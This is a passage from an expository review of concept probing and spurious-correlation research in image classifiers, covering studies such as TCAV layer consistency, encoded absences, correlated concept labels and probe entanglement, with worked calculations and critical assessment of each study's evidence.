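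The logit gap, averaged over the four runs, falls from 10.2 for familiar feet to 2.6 for new ones. Ranking the runs by their gap for new feet gives the same order as ranking them by the accuracy of the probe fitted on training robots, while the other probe scores almost 100% in every run. Four runs are weak evidence, but they suggest that a probe fitted on familiar images better indicates what information the rest of the network can use.

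The near-perfect scores show that the new foot shapes remain distinguishable in the network, but not that the network extended a general notion of pointiness to them. There are only four new shapes, and the probe was fitted on examples of all four. Even if the network merely represents the four drawings differently, a linear probe with 96 inputs could probably sort them into any two pairs, including pointy and flat.

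Training on an incomplete concept list can also make a representation less useful. Another variant in the benchmark, the ECBM, uses one encoding of the image both to detect concepts and to predict the label. When Skirzyński and colleagues retrained it without the part of the objective that rewards correct concept predictions, average accuracy rose from 66% to 77% on robots with new feet and from 80% to 86% on the rest.

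#### Removing the most influential images

In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) started with concepts in the training set and removed the images that seemed to matter most for learning them. They trained 20 ResNet-18 networks on a tenth of ImageNet, about 128,000 images. They then fitted probes for two concepts, snakes and transitions from a finely textured region to a smooth one, such as fur against a plain background.

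Konz and colleagues ranked the training images with TRAK, which estimates how much each image contributed to a given prediction, here the probe's answer. They removed the top 100, 1,000 or 10,000 images, retrained the networks and fitted new probes. Probe accuracy didn't change for either concept, even when the probes could use only a few units. They conclude that networks learn a concept from many examples rather than a few special ones, and that removing the images did not change the concept's location in the network.

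The claim about location is the weaker one because Konz and colleagues probed the retrained networks at only one layer, where both concepts had been most decodable before. The concepts were still decodable there, but the experiment cannot rule out a change in other layers.

Removing the 10,000 images also falls far short of removing a concept entirely. They made up about 8% of the training set. That is more than four times the number of snake photographs (about 2,200), but the researchers selected images by influence rather than content and do not report how many snake photographs remained. Transitions between texture and smoothness occur in so many photographs that a cut of this size could hardly eliminate them. The probe sets also stayed the same, so each new snake probe still learned from all 2,200 snake photographs. The researchers tested the texture probes on only 20 images, so one extra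 mistake changes accuracy by five percentage points.

In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained AlexNet on images that contained no faces. The network showed no significant deficit in categorising faces or telling them apart. It still developed groups of units that responded selectively to faces, but these units were less specific to faces than those in a normally trained network.

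Some of that selectivity may not come from training. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (2021) reports face-selective units in networks with random weights. Training on 500 ImageNet classes without recognisable faces made those units less selective. This resembles the partial suppression that Hermann and Lampinen found for features a task doesn't need.

Complete removal has a much larger effect when nobody supplies examples of the concept afterwards. *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI* (2026) studies a system that decodes what a person is looking at from brain scans. Deleting all 1,934 animal images from the training set eliminated almost all of the system's recall for animals, while deleting the same number of other images had essentially no effect. This system has to produce the missing concept by itself, whereas a new snake or face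 probe learns from images of snakes or faces. The probe's success therefore shows only that the network keeps those images distinguishable from others.

### Concepts missing from one class

Suppose every benign lesion in the training set has a coloured patch next to it and no malignant lesion does. A network could learn that a patch means "benign", that a missing patch means "malignant", or both. These rules agree on every training image, but they can involve different units and outputs.

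Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, say that a unit *encodes the absence* of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the unit's activation:

z(image with concept) < z(image without concept).

A network can build such a unit by combining a negative weight on whatever detects the concept with a positive input, such as a constant or another concept. For example, a unit that computes 1 − 2 × patch equals 1 without a patch and −1 with one.

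Common tools for explaining networks miss such units. Attribution methods score each part of an image by how much it contributed to an output. An image of a malignant lesion without a patch has no patch pixels to score, so these methods can only highlight other parts of the image. Feature visualisation looks for the images that activate a unit most, and those images lack the concept that suppresses it. Linear probes don't help either, because reversing the signs of a probe's weights and constant turns a probe for "patch" into an equally accurate probe for "no patch".

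Hesse and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a small network trained to detect whether an image contained a green pixel. The output for "no green pixel" had a positive weight on red and blue pixels and a negative weight on green ones, but standard attribution for that output highlighted only the red and blue pixels. The solution is to compute the attribution for a class on images from *other* classes, where the concept that suppresses the class is present and receives a negative score. Visualisation can similarly use the images that activate the unit *least*. Both changes revealed the green pixel.

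Hesse and colleagues also looked for encoded absences in networks trained on ImageNet. For each of the 2,048 channels (maps of one unit's responses across the image) at the end of a ResNet-50, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner. Random patches lowered the mean activation from 0.18 to 0.16, and patches chosen for activating the channel least lowered it to 0.03. The difference between the two kinds of patch was statistically significant for 2,036 channels. But we would expect most channels to react to patches chosen this way, and the patterns in those patches may not match any concept that people could name.

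The effect on the network's predictions is much smaller when pasted patches cannot add new evidence. Pasting eight of the least activating patches for a correctly classified image's most important channel into that image changed the prediction in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. However, a patch showing part of another dog also adds evidence for that dog. Preventing every unit's activation from rising reduced the figures to 8.2% and 3.5%.

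#### A planted absence in skin-lesion images

The clearest evidence comes from a bias that Hesse and colleagues introduced deliberately. They took 1,168 skin-lesion photographs, half benign and half malignant, and added a coloured patch to every benign one. They trained one network on these images in the ordinary way. They trained a second with an added penalty whenever the patch contributed to the "benign" output, which is an established way to discourage reliance on an artifact. They trained a third with a penalty for the patch's contribution to either output, and a fourth, for comparison, on images without patches.

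| Network | Benign, with patch | Malignant, no patch | Benign, no patch | Malignant, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 99% | 4% | 0% |
| Penalty on "benign" output | 96% | 88% | 66% | 17% |
| Penalty on both outputs | 91% | 88% | 74% | 43% |
| Trained without patches | not reported | 77% | 84% | not reported |

The first two accuracy columns reproduce the training bias, and the last two invert it. After ordinary training, average accuracy was 99% with the training bias and 2% with the inverted bias. Without patches it was 51%, because the network classified nearly every lesion as malignant. It evidently treated the absence of a patch as evidence of cancer instead of relying on the lesion itself.

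Penalising only the "benign" output raised average accuracy to 41% under the inverted bias and 77% without patches. This correction is incomplete because the model's answer depends on the difference between the two outputs. If a patch adds 2 to "benign" and subtracts 2 from "malignant", it shifts the difference by 4, and removing the effect on "benign" still leaves a shift of 2. Penalising both outputs raised the averages to 59% and 81%.

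The network trained without patches also averaged 81% on images without patches, so Hesse and colleagues conclude that their method removed the bias. That conclusion seems too strong, because adding a patch to a malignant lesion still cut the corrected network's accuracy from 88% to 43%. Some of the drop might occur in any network, because the patch changes the image, but without results for the fourth network on patched images, we can't tell how much.

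The "no bias" test set contains no patches, so it cannot show how a network responds to one. This limitation mattered even more when only half of the training samples carried the bias. All three biased networks then scored 82% or 83% without patches, but under the inverted bias they scored 41% after ordinary training, 46% with the penalty on one output and 64% with the penalty on both.

### Concepts that always occur together

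*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives an example of the remaining problem, a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the top left or bottom right. The network learned to classify by location, and its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer matched shape. The paper points out that a network cannot infer from such images that shape was the intended rule.

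Suppose a model's output is a weighted sum of two concepts, w₁a + w₂b, with a and b each coded as +1 or −1. If a = b in every training image, the output is (w₁ + w₂)a, and only the sum of the weights affects the training loss. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) therefore fit the data equally well. For a new image with a = +1 and b = −1, they give outputs of 1, −1 and 0.

Because the training data don't separate the two concepts, the training procedure determines how much the network relies on each. In the earlier two-unit example, the first concept is encoded at ±3 and the second at ±1. Gradient descent from zero weights gives the first concept three times the weight, and its value is also three times as large, so it contributes nine times as much to the output. When the two concepts conflict, the output follows the first.

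*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) tested which cues networks prefer when colour, shape and size each predict an image's class perfectly. With three classes, the training set has only 3 of the 27 possible combinations. Networks still preferred some cues to others, and the paper attributes this to how short a description each cue needs, an explanation similar to the compression account of Marty and colleagues. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) recommends finding out which cue a network learned by testing it on images in which the cues disagree and scoring its answers against each cue in turn.

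#### When two concept labels are identical

Concepts can also be inseparable from each other, rather than from the class label. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, studied this in the detectors of concept bottleneck models. They rendered scenes containing two to four objects, with six possible shapes, and trained a ResNet-18 to report which shapes were present. For each of the 15 pairs of shapes, they made a training set in which the two were always both present or both absent. They then tested the network on images without the correlation. These are 5 of the 15 results (an icosphere is a ball made of flat triangles, and a torus is a ring):

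| Pair | Accuracy, first shape | Accuracy, second shape |
|---|---|---|
| Torus and icosphere | 99.5% | 43.1% |
| Cone and cube | 99.8% | 45.1% |
| Cone and icosphere | 87.1% | 57.8% |
| Torus and cone | 77.5% | 67.2% |
| Sphere and icosphere | 72.5% | 72.0% |

Sometimes the network learned one shape and ignored the other, and sometimes it did moderately badly on both. Yet in all 15 pairs the two accuracies add up to between 142% and 147%, probably because the two shapes had identical labels in training. Training therefore didn't teach the network to give different answers for them, and if a test image contains only one of the two, giving the same answer for both makes one answer right and the other wrong.

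The sum of the two accuracies can also be estimated. If test images contain two, three or four different shapes equally often, and the shapes are random, then any given pair is both present or both absent in about 44% of images. A network that gives the same answer for both shapes can be right about both in those images, but about only one in the remaining 56%, so its two accuracies should add up to about 2 × 44% + 56% = 144%. A network that reports an icosphere whenever it detects a torus would score 100% on the torus and 44% on the icosphere, while one that reports both shapes whenever it detects either would score 72% on each. The measured results include cases close to both of these extremes.

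Accuracy also fell on shapes outside the correlated pair. When cubes and cones always occurred together, accuracy on cylinders fell to 80.7%, although cylinders were uncorrelated with either. Heidemann and colleagues suggest that cubes and cylinders look similar and share learned features, so a network that doesn't learn cubes properly also lacks features it needs for cylinders. Training a separate network for each shape raised cylinder accuracy by 18.3 percentage points, which supports this explanation.

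A few training images that break the correlation between two concepts help considerably. Accuracy on icospheres dropped only once the correlation between torus and icosphere reached about 0.9, where roughly 5% of images contain exactly one of the two. With less training data, the drop began at weaker correlations, apparently because the number of these exceptions matters as well as their share.

These accuracies measure the network's answers, so they don't show that the icosphere was missing from its representations. Fitting a new readout recovered the core feature on most of the Dominoes datasets and might have recovered the icosphere too, but Heidemann and colleagues did not fit new probes.

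Ordinary testing can hide a network's failure to learn a concept. One network, trained with a correlation of 0.89 on half of the data, had not learned icospheres properly, but its accuracy on a test set with the same correlation did not reveal this. The researchers detected the failure by separately scoring images that contained only one of the two shapes, and by deleting the icosphere and checking whether the answer changed. They found similar signs in detectors trained on CUB, the source of the bird photographs in Waterbirds. After they edited out a bird's bill, the network still gave confident answers about the bill's colour, length and shape. For two of these concepts, it did so even after they removed the whole head.

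To reduce the problem, Heidemann and colleagues gave more weight in training to images that contained only one of the correlated shapes. At a correlation of 0.94, weighting these images 14 times as heavily raised accuracy on icospheres from 71.9% to 80.6%. At a correlation of 1, the training set has no such images, so someone has to add them, and it may not be possible to get them from real photographs. In the researchers' collection of German traffic signs, the octagonal shape and the word "stop" appear only on the stop sign, so separating the two concepts would require pictures of signs that don't exist.

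## In which layers and directions does the concept information sit?

To find where a network encodes a water background, a researcher must pick a layer and estimate a direction in that layer's space. In a convolutional network, the direction may also cover only part of the image. Two researchers who probe the same network for the same concept can reach opposite conclusions about its effect if they choose differently.

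### Choosing a layer

Probes for the class label tend to improve with depth. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted linear probes throughout Inception v3, an image network trained on ImageNet, and found that the classes became steadily easier to separate in deeper layers.

Other concepts can show the opposite trend. In *Explaining Explainability* (2024), Nicolson, Schut and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma and probed it for two artifacts, blacked-out corners and blacked-out borders. Probe accuracy for both fell in the later layers, which they think is because both artifacts depend on position. That would fit the results of earlier attempts to reconstruct images from activations. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), those attempts showed that shallow layers preserve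 photographic detail, while deeper layers keep content that varies less with such detail.

It is tempting to conclude that a layer with a better probe contains more information about the concept. In their work on probing, Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025), in *On the Performance of Concept Probing*, interpret higher accuracy in this way. But between layers of the same network this can't be literally right. Each layer computes its output from earlier ones, so it cannot add information about the image:

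I(Y; Hᵢ₊₁) ≤ I(Y; Hᵢ),

where Y is the label or concept, Hᵢ is the representation in layer i, and I is the mutual information, the number of bits that one provides about the other. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) explains the apparent gain as information becoming easier for a linear probe to use.

For example, suppose a concept is present exactly when two activations a and b, each +1 or −1, differ. If a layer contains the pair (a, b), any straight boundary misclassifies at least one of the four combinations, so a linear probe cannot exceed 75% accuracy when they are equally common. If the next layer computes the product ab, a linear probe scores 100%, because the product is −1 exactly when a and b differ. Yet both layers contain the full one bit of information about the concept, and a probe with its own hidden layer could score 100%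 on the first. The 2023 paper confirms that more powerful probes reduce the apparent gain with depth.

No layer can have more information about a concept than the image does, so information alone cannot identify the best layer to probe. In *Concept Probing* (2025), Ribeiro and colleagues choose the layer automatically, based on how informative and how regular its representations are with respect to the concept. They validated the method on several networks and datasets. Regularity presumably matters because a representation can contain a concept in a form that a simple probe cannot use, as the pair (a, b) does.

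Another possible criterion is the *margin*, the distance between the probe's boundary and the nearest examples. The 2023 paper shows that a larger margin makes a linear probe's estimate of the information more accurate. The margin can also distinguish between layers where probes are equally accurate. In the earlier two-unit example, the easy and hard features are both perfectly decodable, but the easy feature has a margin of 3 and the hard feature has a margin of 1.

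As a baseline for probes, Ribeiro and colleagues' results show how well linear models can detect concepts directly from the pixels. Across their six datasets, accuracy was 84% for concepts in German traffic signs, such as a blue sign or a black symbol, but between 52% and 63% in the other five. A probe that scores 84% in an early layer of a traffic-sign network may therefore reflect only information that was already in the pixels.

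#### The best layer for what?

The layer with the most accurate probe may not be the one where the concept forms. Networks with residual connections add each layer's output to what came before, so a concept computed early can remain decodable much later. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), a study of language models, therefore looks for the layer where the average probe score for examples with the concept rises most steeply, and requires accuracy there to be within 2–8% of the peak. The same problem probably arises in image networks such as ResNets, which also have residual connections. The paper describes the resulting direction as causally grounded, but a steep rise in a probe's score is a correlation and doesn't show that later layers use the direction.

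Researchers with other aims choose layers differently. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026), a study of networks that recognise individual animals, uses layer 9 because pushing representations along a concept direction there gave the best balance between a strong effect and little loss of performance. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) selects several layers to build a better classifier. Its method starts with a layer where a linear probe fits well and the variance is spread fairly evenly across directions. It then removes from the remaining layers whatever the selected ones already provide, and looks for layers that help predict the rest. This is sensible for building a classifier, but the method could skip a layer that the network depends on if a selected layer already contains the same information.

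### Why directions in different layers disagree

Nicolson and colleagues asked whether concept directions in two layers can mean the same thing. They used ImageNet and their own Elements dataset, in which each image contains several simple objects. The researchers control each object's colour, brightness, size, shape, texture, texture shift and coordinates. A class can require a combination such as "striped triangle". Because the stripes and the triangle in an image may belong to different objects, a network cannot solve this task by checking for each separately.

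Let f be the part of the network that turns the representation z in an earlier layer into the representation f(z) in a later one. Nicolson and colleagues call a direction u in the earlier layer and a direction v in the later one *consistent* if

f(z + u) = f(z) + v

for every input. In other words, moving along u in the earlier layer always has the same effect as moving along v in the later one.

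If f only multiplies z by a matrix M, the condition holds with v = Mu. But most networks also apply nonlinear steps, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. For example, if f(z) = max(0, z) and u = 1, adding u to z = 2 raises the output by 1, but adding u to z = −3 leaves the output at 0, so no single v works for both.

To see which functions do satisfy the condition, choose any matrix M for which Mu = v, and define g(z) = f(z) − Mz. Then

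g(z + u) = f(z) + v − Mz − Mu = g(z).

So g is periodic with period u, and f must be the sum of a periodic function, a linear function and a constant. Nicolson and colleagues consider it unlikely that a network would have exactly the period of a concept direction. In practice, two directions can therefore agree exactly only if the network acts linearly along u.

The proof rules out exact agreement, but directions that agree approximately could still be useful. The researchers therefore measured the error

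‖f(z + u) − (f(z) + v)‖

for the concept "striped" near the end of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, after scaling the steps to keep the activations realistic. Ordinary concept directions had a smaller error than random ones, so the two layers' directions were related. Adjusting v to minimise the error reduced it further, but not to zero. Nicolson and colleagues speculate that different layers represent different components of the same concept.

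#### Contradictory scores

This affects a popular test called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. It measures how often a small step along a concept direction v raises the network's output for a class:

TCAV score = share of the class's images for which ∇h(z) · v > 0.

Here h is the part of the network from the probed layer to the output for that class, and ∇h(z) is its gradient at the image's representation z. The test compares the score with the scores of directions fitted to random sets of images.

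In Elements, probes for shape were over 93% accurate in every layer that Nicolson and colleagues tested, but for the class "solid red squares", the score for "cross" indicated a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next. In the ImageNet network, probes for stripes were over 96% accurate in every layer tested. Scores in one late layer suggested that stripes made both "tiger" and "leopard" more likely, while scores in earlier layers suggested no sensitivity. Leopards have spots, so the stripes direction in the late layer may represent patterned fur more generally.

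To find out how common such disagreement is, the researchers calculated

consistency = |2 × (share of layers above the random level − 0.5)|.

The score is 1 if the influence has the same sign in all layers and 0 if the layers split evenly. With four layers, a three-to-one split gives 0.5. The average was 0.841 for Elements and 0.868 for a selection of ImageNet classes and concepts. Even splits were rare (5.5% and 2.1% of cases), but 23% of the Elements cases and 14% of the ImageNet cases scored 0.5 or lower. Probing a single layer therefore has a fair chance of giving a different sign from the one found in a substantial minority of the other layers.

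In the melanoma network, the TCAV score for rulers was above the random level in one layer and below it in a later one, although the probes for the two layers differed in accuracy by less than 1%. Probe accuracy gave no reason to prefer either layer, so Nicolson and colleagues drew no conclusion about whether rulers influence the diagnosis.

### Directions that represent more than one concept

A direction labelled "red" may also respond to triangles. Nicolson and colleagues call a concept direction *entangled* with a second concept if images with the second concept score higher along that direction than images without it. They trained networks on three versions of Elements and compared the "red" and "triangle" directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

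| Association in the training images | Similarity of "red" and "triangle" |
|---|---|
| All combinations of colour, shape and texture equally common | No positive similarity |
| Only triangles are red | Small and positive |
| Red and triangle occur only together | Nearly that of a concept with itself |

Some of this similarity may come from the images used to fit the probes, since the negative examples resembled each network's training images. So the experiment doesn't fully separate what the network learned from the effect of the probe's own training images.

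The directions for concepts that exclude each other often had negative similarity. An object in Elements has only one colour, so the direction for "red" also meant "not blue" and "not green". Moving a representation along the "red" direction can therefore change an output by making the representation less blue, even if the output doesn't depend on red.

Entanglement also distorted the TCAV scores. For the class "striped triangles", the network trained on balanced images had high scores across several layers only for "striped" and "triangle". The network trained on images in which only triangles were red also had a high score for "red". Nicolson and colleagues consider that score misleading because this network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle, so it probably didn't use colour.

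However, those images cannot show whether the network relies on colour. If red added to the evidence from shape for "striped triangle", the network would still classify every striped triangle correctly. A red striped square is a better test, because a network that relies on colour might mistake it for a striped triangle.

### Position in the image

The activations of a convolutional layer form a grid, with a set of units at each position. A concept direction has a weight for every unit at every position, so it can represent "stripes on the left" instead of stripes in general.

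Suppose a layer has one unit that detects stripes in the left half of the image and another that detects them in the right half. If all the striped images in the probe set have stripes on the left, the probe could learn the weights (1, 0) and miss stripes on the right. If the stripes occur on both sides, it could learn (1, 1).

Nicolson and colleagues checked for this by calculating the length of the direction's weight vector at each position. They moved objects in Elements and greyed out parts of ImageNet photographs to make probe sets in which a concept appeared only in certain places. The resulting directions had larger weights in those parts of the grid. When the concept could appear anywhere, the average weights were nearly uniform.

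They then trained a network to recognise "striped triangles on the left". Directions for stripes and triangles on the left had high TCAV scores, while scores for the same concepts on the right often did not differ significantly from those of random directions. The network was more sensitive to these concepts on the left, as the task required. A single direction for stripes anywhere in the image would not have shown this difference.

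In the melanoma network, the directions for medical concepts had their largest weights in the centre, where the photographs show the lesion. In earlier layers, the direction for dark corners had large weights in the corners. The direction for dark borders mostly covered the top edge, which suggested that the probe images were unbalanced. Randomly flipping the probe images improved probe accuracy for dark corners, dark borders and rulers, but barely changed the emphasis on the top edge. The researchers concluded that the network itself encodes dark borders asymmetrically.

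### From a direction to the output

Because the readout is linear, a researcher can calculate a concept's effect on the logits from the readout weights. Suppose the last representation has three numbers. The first is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, the second is +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background, and the third encodes something unrelated.

If the readout weights for "waterbird" are (1, 0, 0), the background is decodable but has no effect on that logit, as in the earlier two-number example. If the weights are (1, 0.8, 0), switching the background from −1 to +1 adds 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 to the logit. With no constant term, a waterbird has a logit of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 on land and 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 on water.

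As with the patches on skin lesions, what matters for the prediction is the gap between the classes' logits. If the weights for "landbird" are (−1, 0.8, 0), switching the background adds 1.6 to both logits and leaves the gap between them unchanged. If they are (−1, −0.8, 0), the switch adds 1.6 to one logit and subtracts 1.6 from the other, so the gap changes by 3.2. In general,

change in the gap between classes j and k = (wⱼ − wₖ) · Δz,

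where wⱼ and wₖ are the two rows of readout weights and Δz is the change in the representation when the concept changes. A zero weight in one row therefore doesn't guarantee that the concept has no influence on the prediction, and a large weight doesn't guarantee that it has one.

In earlier layers, the background's effect can differ from image to image. Suppose a unit in the next layer computes max(0, bird + background − 1), where each input is 1 for water and −1 for land. Switching the background from land to water raises the unit from 0 to 1 for a waterbird but leaves it at 0 for a landbird, so no fixed weight describes both cases. TCAV partly addresses this by measuring the slope separately for each image, but the slope can miss the effect of a larger change. For the waterbird on land, the sum inside the brackets is −1, so a tiny change in the background has no effect, although a complete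 switch does.

### The direction depends on how a researcher estimates it

Even in the last layer, the calculation requires the right Δz, which a probe's weights may not provide. Suppose two units contain c + n and n, where c is the concept, coded as +1 or −1, and n is an unrelated disturbance such as brightness. A probe with weights (1, −1) subtracts the second unit from the first and recovers c perfectly. But switching the concept from −1 to +1 changes only the first unit, so Δz is (2, 0).

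Suppose the readout weights are (1, 1). Along the probe's direction, the effect seems to be 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, but the real effect of switching the concept is 1 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 2. Someone who relied on the probe's direction would wrongly conclude that the concept doesn't affect the output. As Pahde and colleagues warn, the best separating direction can differ from the one along which the concept varies.

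An alternative is to subtract the average representation of images without the concept from the average of those with it. If n is unrelated to c in the probe set, this gives approximately (2, 0), the correct Δz. But it makes a worse classifier, because scores along this direction still include the disturbance. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* found that two kinds of trained linear probe performed almost identically in every layer, while the difference between averages decoded the concepts much less well. For an animal's sex, the difference between averages had a best AUROC of only 0.77. (AUROC is the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than one without it, and guessing gives 0.5.) An estimate can therefore decode a concept well without giving an accurate Δz, or the reverse.

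#### More than one direction may be enough

A representation can also contain several copies of a concept. In the three-number example, suppose the third number is another copy of the background and the readout weights are (1, 0, 0.8). A probe might use only the second number, which has a readout weight of zero. Switching the background would still add 1.6 to the readout's output through the third number.

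Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) provide a way to detect this in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*. They look for a *concept subspace*, one or more directions that together encode a concept, and evaluate it with four measures.

| Measure | Definition | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Accuracy of a probe for the concept inside the subspace | High |
| Leakage | Accuracy of a probe for the concept outside the subspace | Low |
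| Purity | Error rate of a probe for another concept inside the subspace | High |
| Interference | Error rate of a probe for another concept outside the subspace | Low |

In the example with two copies, the second number alone has perfect retention but also 100% leakage. An ordinary probe measures only how well the concept can be decoded, so it would not reveal the other copy.

Naowarat and colleagues tested the framework on text and speech rather than images. They used BERT, a language model, to represent short biographies, then estimated subspaces for each person's gender and profession. An ordinary linear probe and LEACE, a method designed to erase concepts, both found gender subspaces with the highest possible retention. The researchers could still decode much of the gender information after removing the probe's subspace, but almost none after removing the LEACE subspace. So a network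 can also encode a concept outside the subspace a probe finds, even when that subspace has the highest possible retention.

The measures can also give different results depending on which concept a researcher starts with. The gender subspace, which had a single dimension, contained almost no usable information about the 28 professions, but the profession subspaces contained information about gender. Testing only the gender subspace would have missed this overlap.

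To avoid overestimating a subspace's quality, the researchers used separate data to estimate the subspace, train the evaluation probes and test them. LEACE guarantees zero leakage on the data used to fit it, but the researchers found substantial leakage when they applied it to new recordings in the speech model HuBERT. Speaker identity was especially difficult because the test speakers were different from those used to estimate the subspace. Increasing the number of speakers used for estimation from 40 to 1,172 helped only a little. Adding dimensions helped more, but the subspace then also contained more information about the sounds being spoken.

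A probe fitted on familiar robot feet often failed on new ones. Similarly, a direction for "land" estimated from forest backgrounds might not capture how a network represents deserts.

### Finding shortcuts in the readout weights

Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, avoid fitting a probe for each concept. Their method, BEE, uses a pretrained model such as CLIP, which represents images and text in the same space, so that a photograph of a fire truck lies close to the words "fire truck". It works in four steps:

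1. Set the initial readout weights for each class to the text representation of the class name.
2. Train the readout on labelled images while keeping the rest of the model frozen. The weights drift towards whatever helps predict the labels, including spurious concepts.
3. Generate captions for the training images, extract keywords from them, and remove any that relate to the classes themselves.
4. Score each remaining concept for each class, and keep the concepts that stand out.

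The score for concept c and class k is

s = wₖ · m(c) − min over k′ of wₖ′ · m(c),

where wₖ contains the trained weights for class k and m(c) is the text representation of the concept. This is the difference between two rows of readout weights along the concept's direction, as in the bird example, with the class least similar to the concept as the comparison. A high score for "fire truck" therefore doesn't show that the concept separates fire trucks from ambulances, which might score almost as high.

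BEE doesn't need images that break the correlation, which helps when a concept matches the label on every available image. Păduraru and colleagues applied it to Waterbirds, CelebA and ImageNet, as well as to online comments and notes from chest examinations. On ImageNet, it flagged "firemen" as a spurious concept for "fire truck".

To check such results, the researchers generated 1,000 images for each of several prompts and classified them with a version of CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet. The model recognised the bird in every image made from "a photo of a peafowl", but in only 5.3% of those made from "firemen and a peafowl". It labelled 93.4% of the latter "fire truck". In another test, accuracy on a Mexican hairless dog fell from 47.5% to 0.9% when the dog was in the lap of a man reading a newspaper, and the model classified 36.6% of these images as "crossword".

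These effects are large, but the prompts change more than one concept. Putting the dog in a reader's lap adds a person and a chair and probably makes the dog smaller. Pasting a newspaper into the original image would isolate its effect better.

BEE's score also doesn't measure the drift, because it uses only the final weights. "Firemen" and "fire truck" were probably close in CLIP's space before training on ImageNet. A high score can therefore identify an association in the final classifier without showing that the ImageNet images caused it. Calculating the same score with the initial weights would show how much of the association came from that training.

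## When does a probe for one concept read another?

Nicolson and colleagues found that a network's "red" direction could also respond to triangles, and some of that overlap may have come from the images they used to fit the probes. A short calculation shows that when two concepts are correlated in the probe images, their fitted directions can be almost identical even if the network keeps the concepts completely separate.

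Suppose a layer's representation of an image is

z = a·u + b·v + noise,

where a and b are two concepts, each coded as +1 if present and −1 if absent, and u and v are the vectors along which the network encodes them. Each concept appears in half of the probe images, and their correlation in the probe set is ρ, so they agree in a share (1 + ρ)/2 of the images. Among images with a = +1, the average value of b is therefore

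(1 + ρ)/2 − (1 − ρ)/2 = ρ,

and among images with a = −1 it is −ρ. Noise that is unrelated to either concept averages out. The mean representation is then u + ρv for images with a and −(u + ρv) for images without it, so the difference between the means is

2(u + ρv).

By the same argument, the difference for b is 2(v + ρu). If u and v are perpendicular unit vectors, the cosine similarity between the two estimated directions is 2ρ/(1 + ρ²).

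| Agreement in the probe set | ρ | Cosine between the estimates for a and b | Cosine between the estimate for a and u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |

At 90% agreement, the cosine is 0.98, so a researcher would probably conclude that the network barely distinguishes the two concepts, even though it encodes them at right angles.

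The error also depends on how strongly the network encodes the other concept. If v is three times as long as u, a correlation of 0.3 (65% agreement) pulls the estimate for a as far from u as a correlation of 0.9 would if u and v were equally long. Lampinen and colleagues found that easy features usually account for more of a representation's variance than hard ones, so a probe for a hard concept is especially likely to pick up an easy concept that is correlated with it.

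In the extreme case, u = 0 and the layer doesn't encode a. The estimated direction is then 2ρv, the direction of b. With ρ = 0.8 and little noise, this probe for a still scores 90%, because a and b agree in 90% of the images. On images where a and b are uncorrelated, its accuracy falls to 50%.

### Probes that never saw their concept

*Probing the Probes* tried to measure how much ordinary probes depend on such companion concepts. It fitted probes near the end of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 for 148 kinds of object, including horses, cars and buildings. Each probe was trained on 50 images with the object and 50 without it. The probes averaged 81% accuracy on balanced test sets.

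The researchers then ran each probe on more images without the object until it had wrongly classified 50 of them as containing it. They fitted a second probe to separate these false positives from the original 50 negative images. The second "horse" probe had no horses among its training examples, but it did almost as well as the first on images of real horses. Across all concepts, the second probes averaged 74%. The mean cosine similarity between the directions of a concept's two probes was 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the related concepts "sink" and "toilet". *Probing the Probes* concludes that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations.

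The cosine of 0.62 is weaker evidence than it looks, because both probes use the same 50 negative images, which makes their directions more similar. If the layer contained only random variation and each direction were a difference between means, the chance deviation of the negative images' mean would enter both differences. In a space with many dimensions, this alone would give a cosine of about 0.5.

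Selecting false positives adds to the similarity because they are, by definition, images that score highly along the first probe's direction, whatever that direction represents. If the activations were pure noise in 100 independent dimensions, and we compared 50 images that score above zero along an arbitrary direction with 50 that score below, the difference between their means would have a cosine of about 0.63 with that direction. With 10,000 dimensions, the cosine would fall to 0.08, so the size of this effect in a real layer depends on how many directions the activations effectively vary in.

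These calculations are for mean differences, but *Probing the Probes* found that its classifiers' directions were very similar to the mean differences. The 0.62 should therefore probably be compared with a value of at least 0.5, which researchers could estimate by repeating the whole procedure with randomly assigned concept labels. The sink and toilet probes are a poor baseline because neither was used to select the other's examples.

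The 74% accuracy is harder to dismiss, since chance similarities don't help a probe on new images. But it doesn't prove that the first probe relied on the wrong concept. Suppose a layer had a single noisy unit for horses. The first probe's false positives would be images in which noise raised this unit's activation, and a second probe fitted to them would use the same unit. The second probe would then recognise horses without having been trained on any, even though both probes used the correct direction. Some false positives may also contain real parts of the concept, such as a cow's hooves and four legs.

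#### Measuring what the probe responds to

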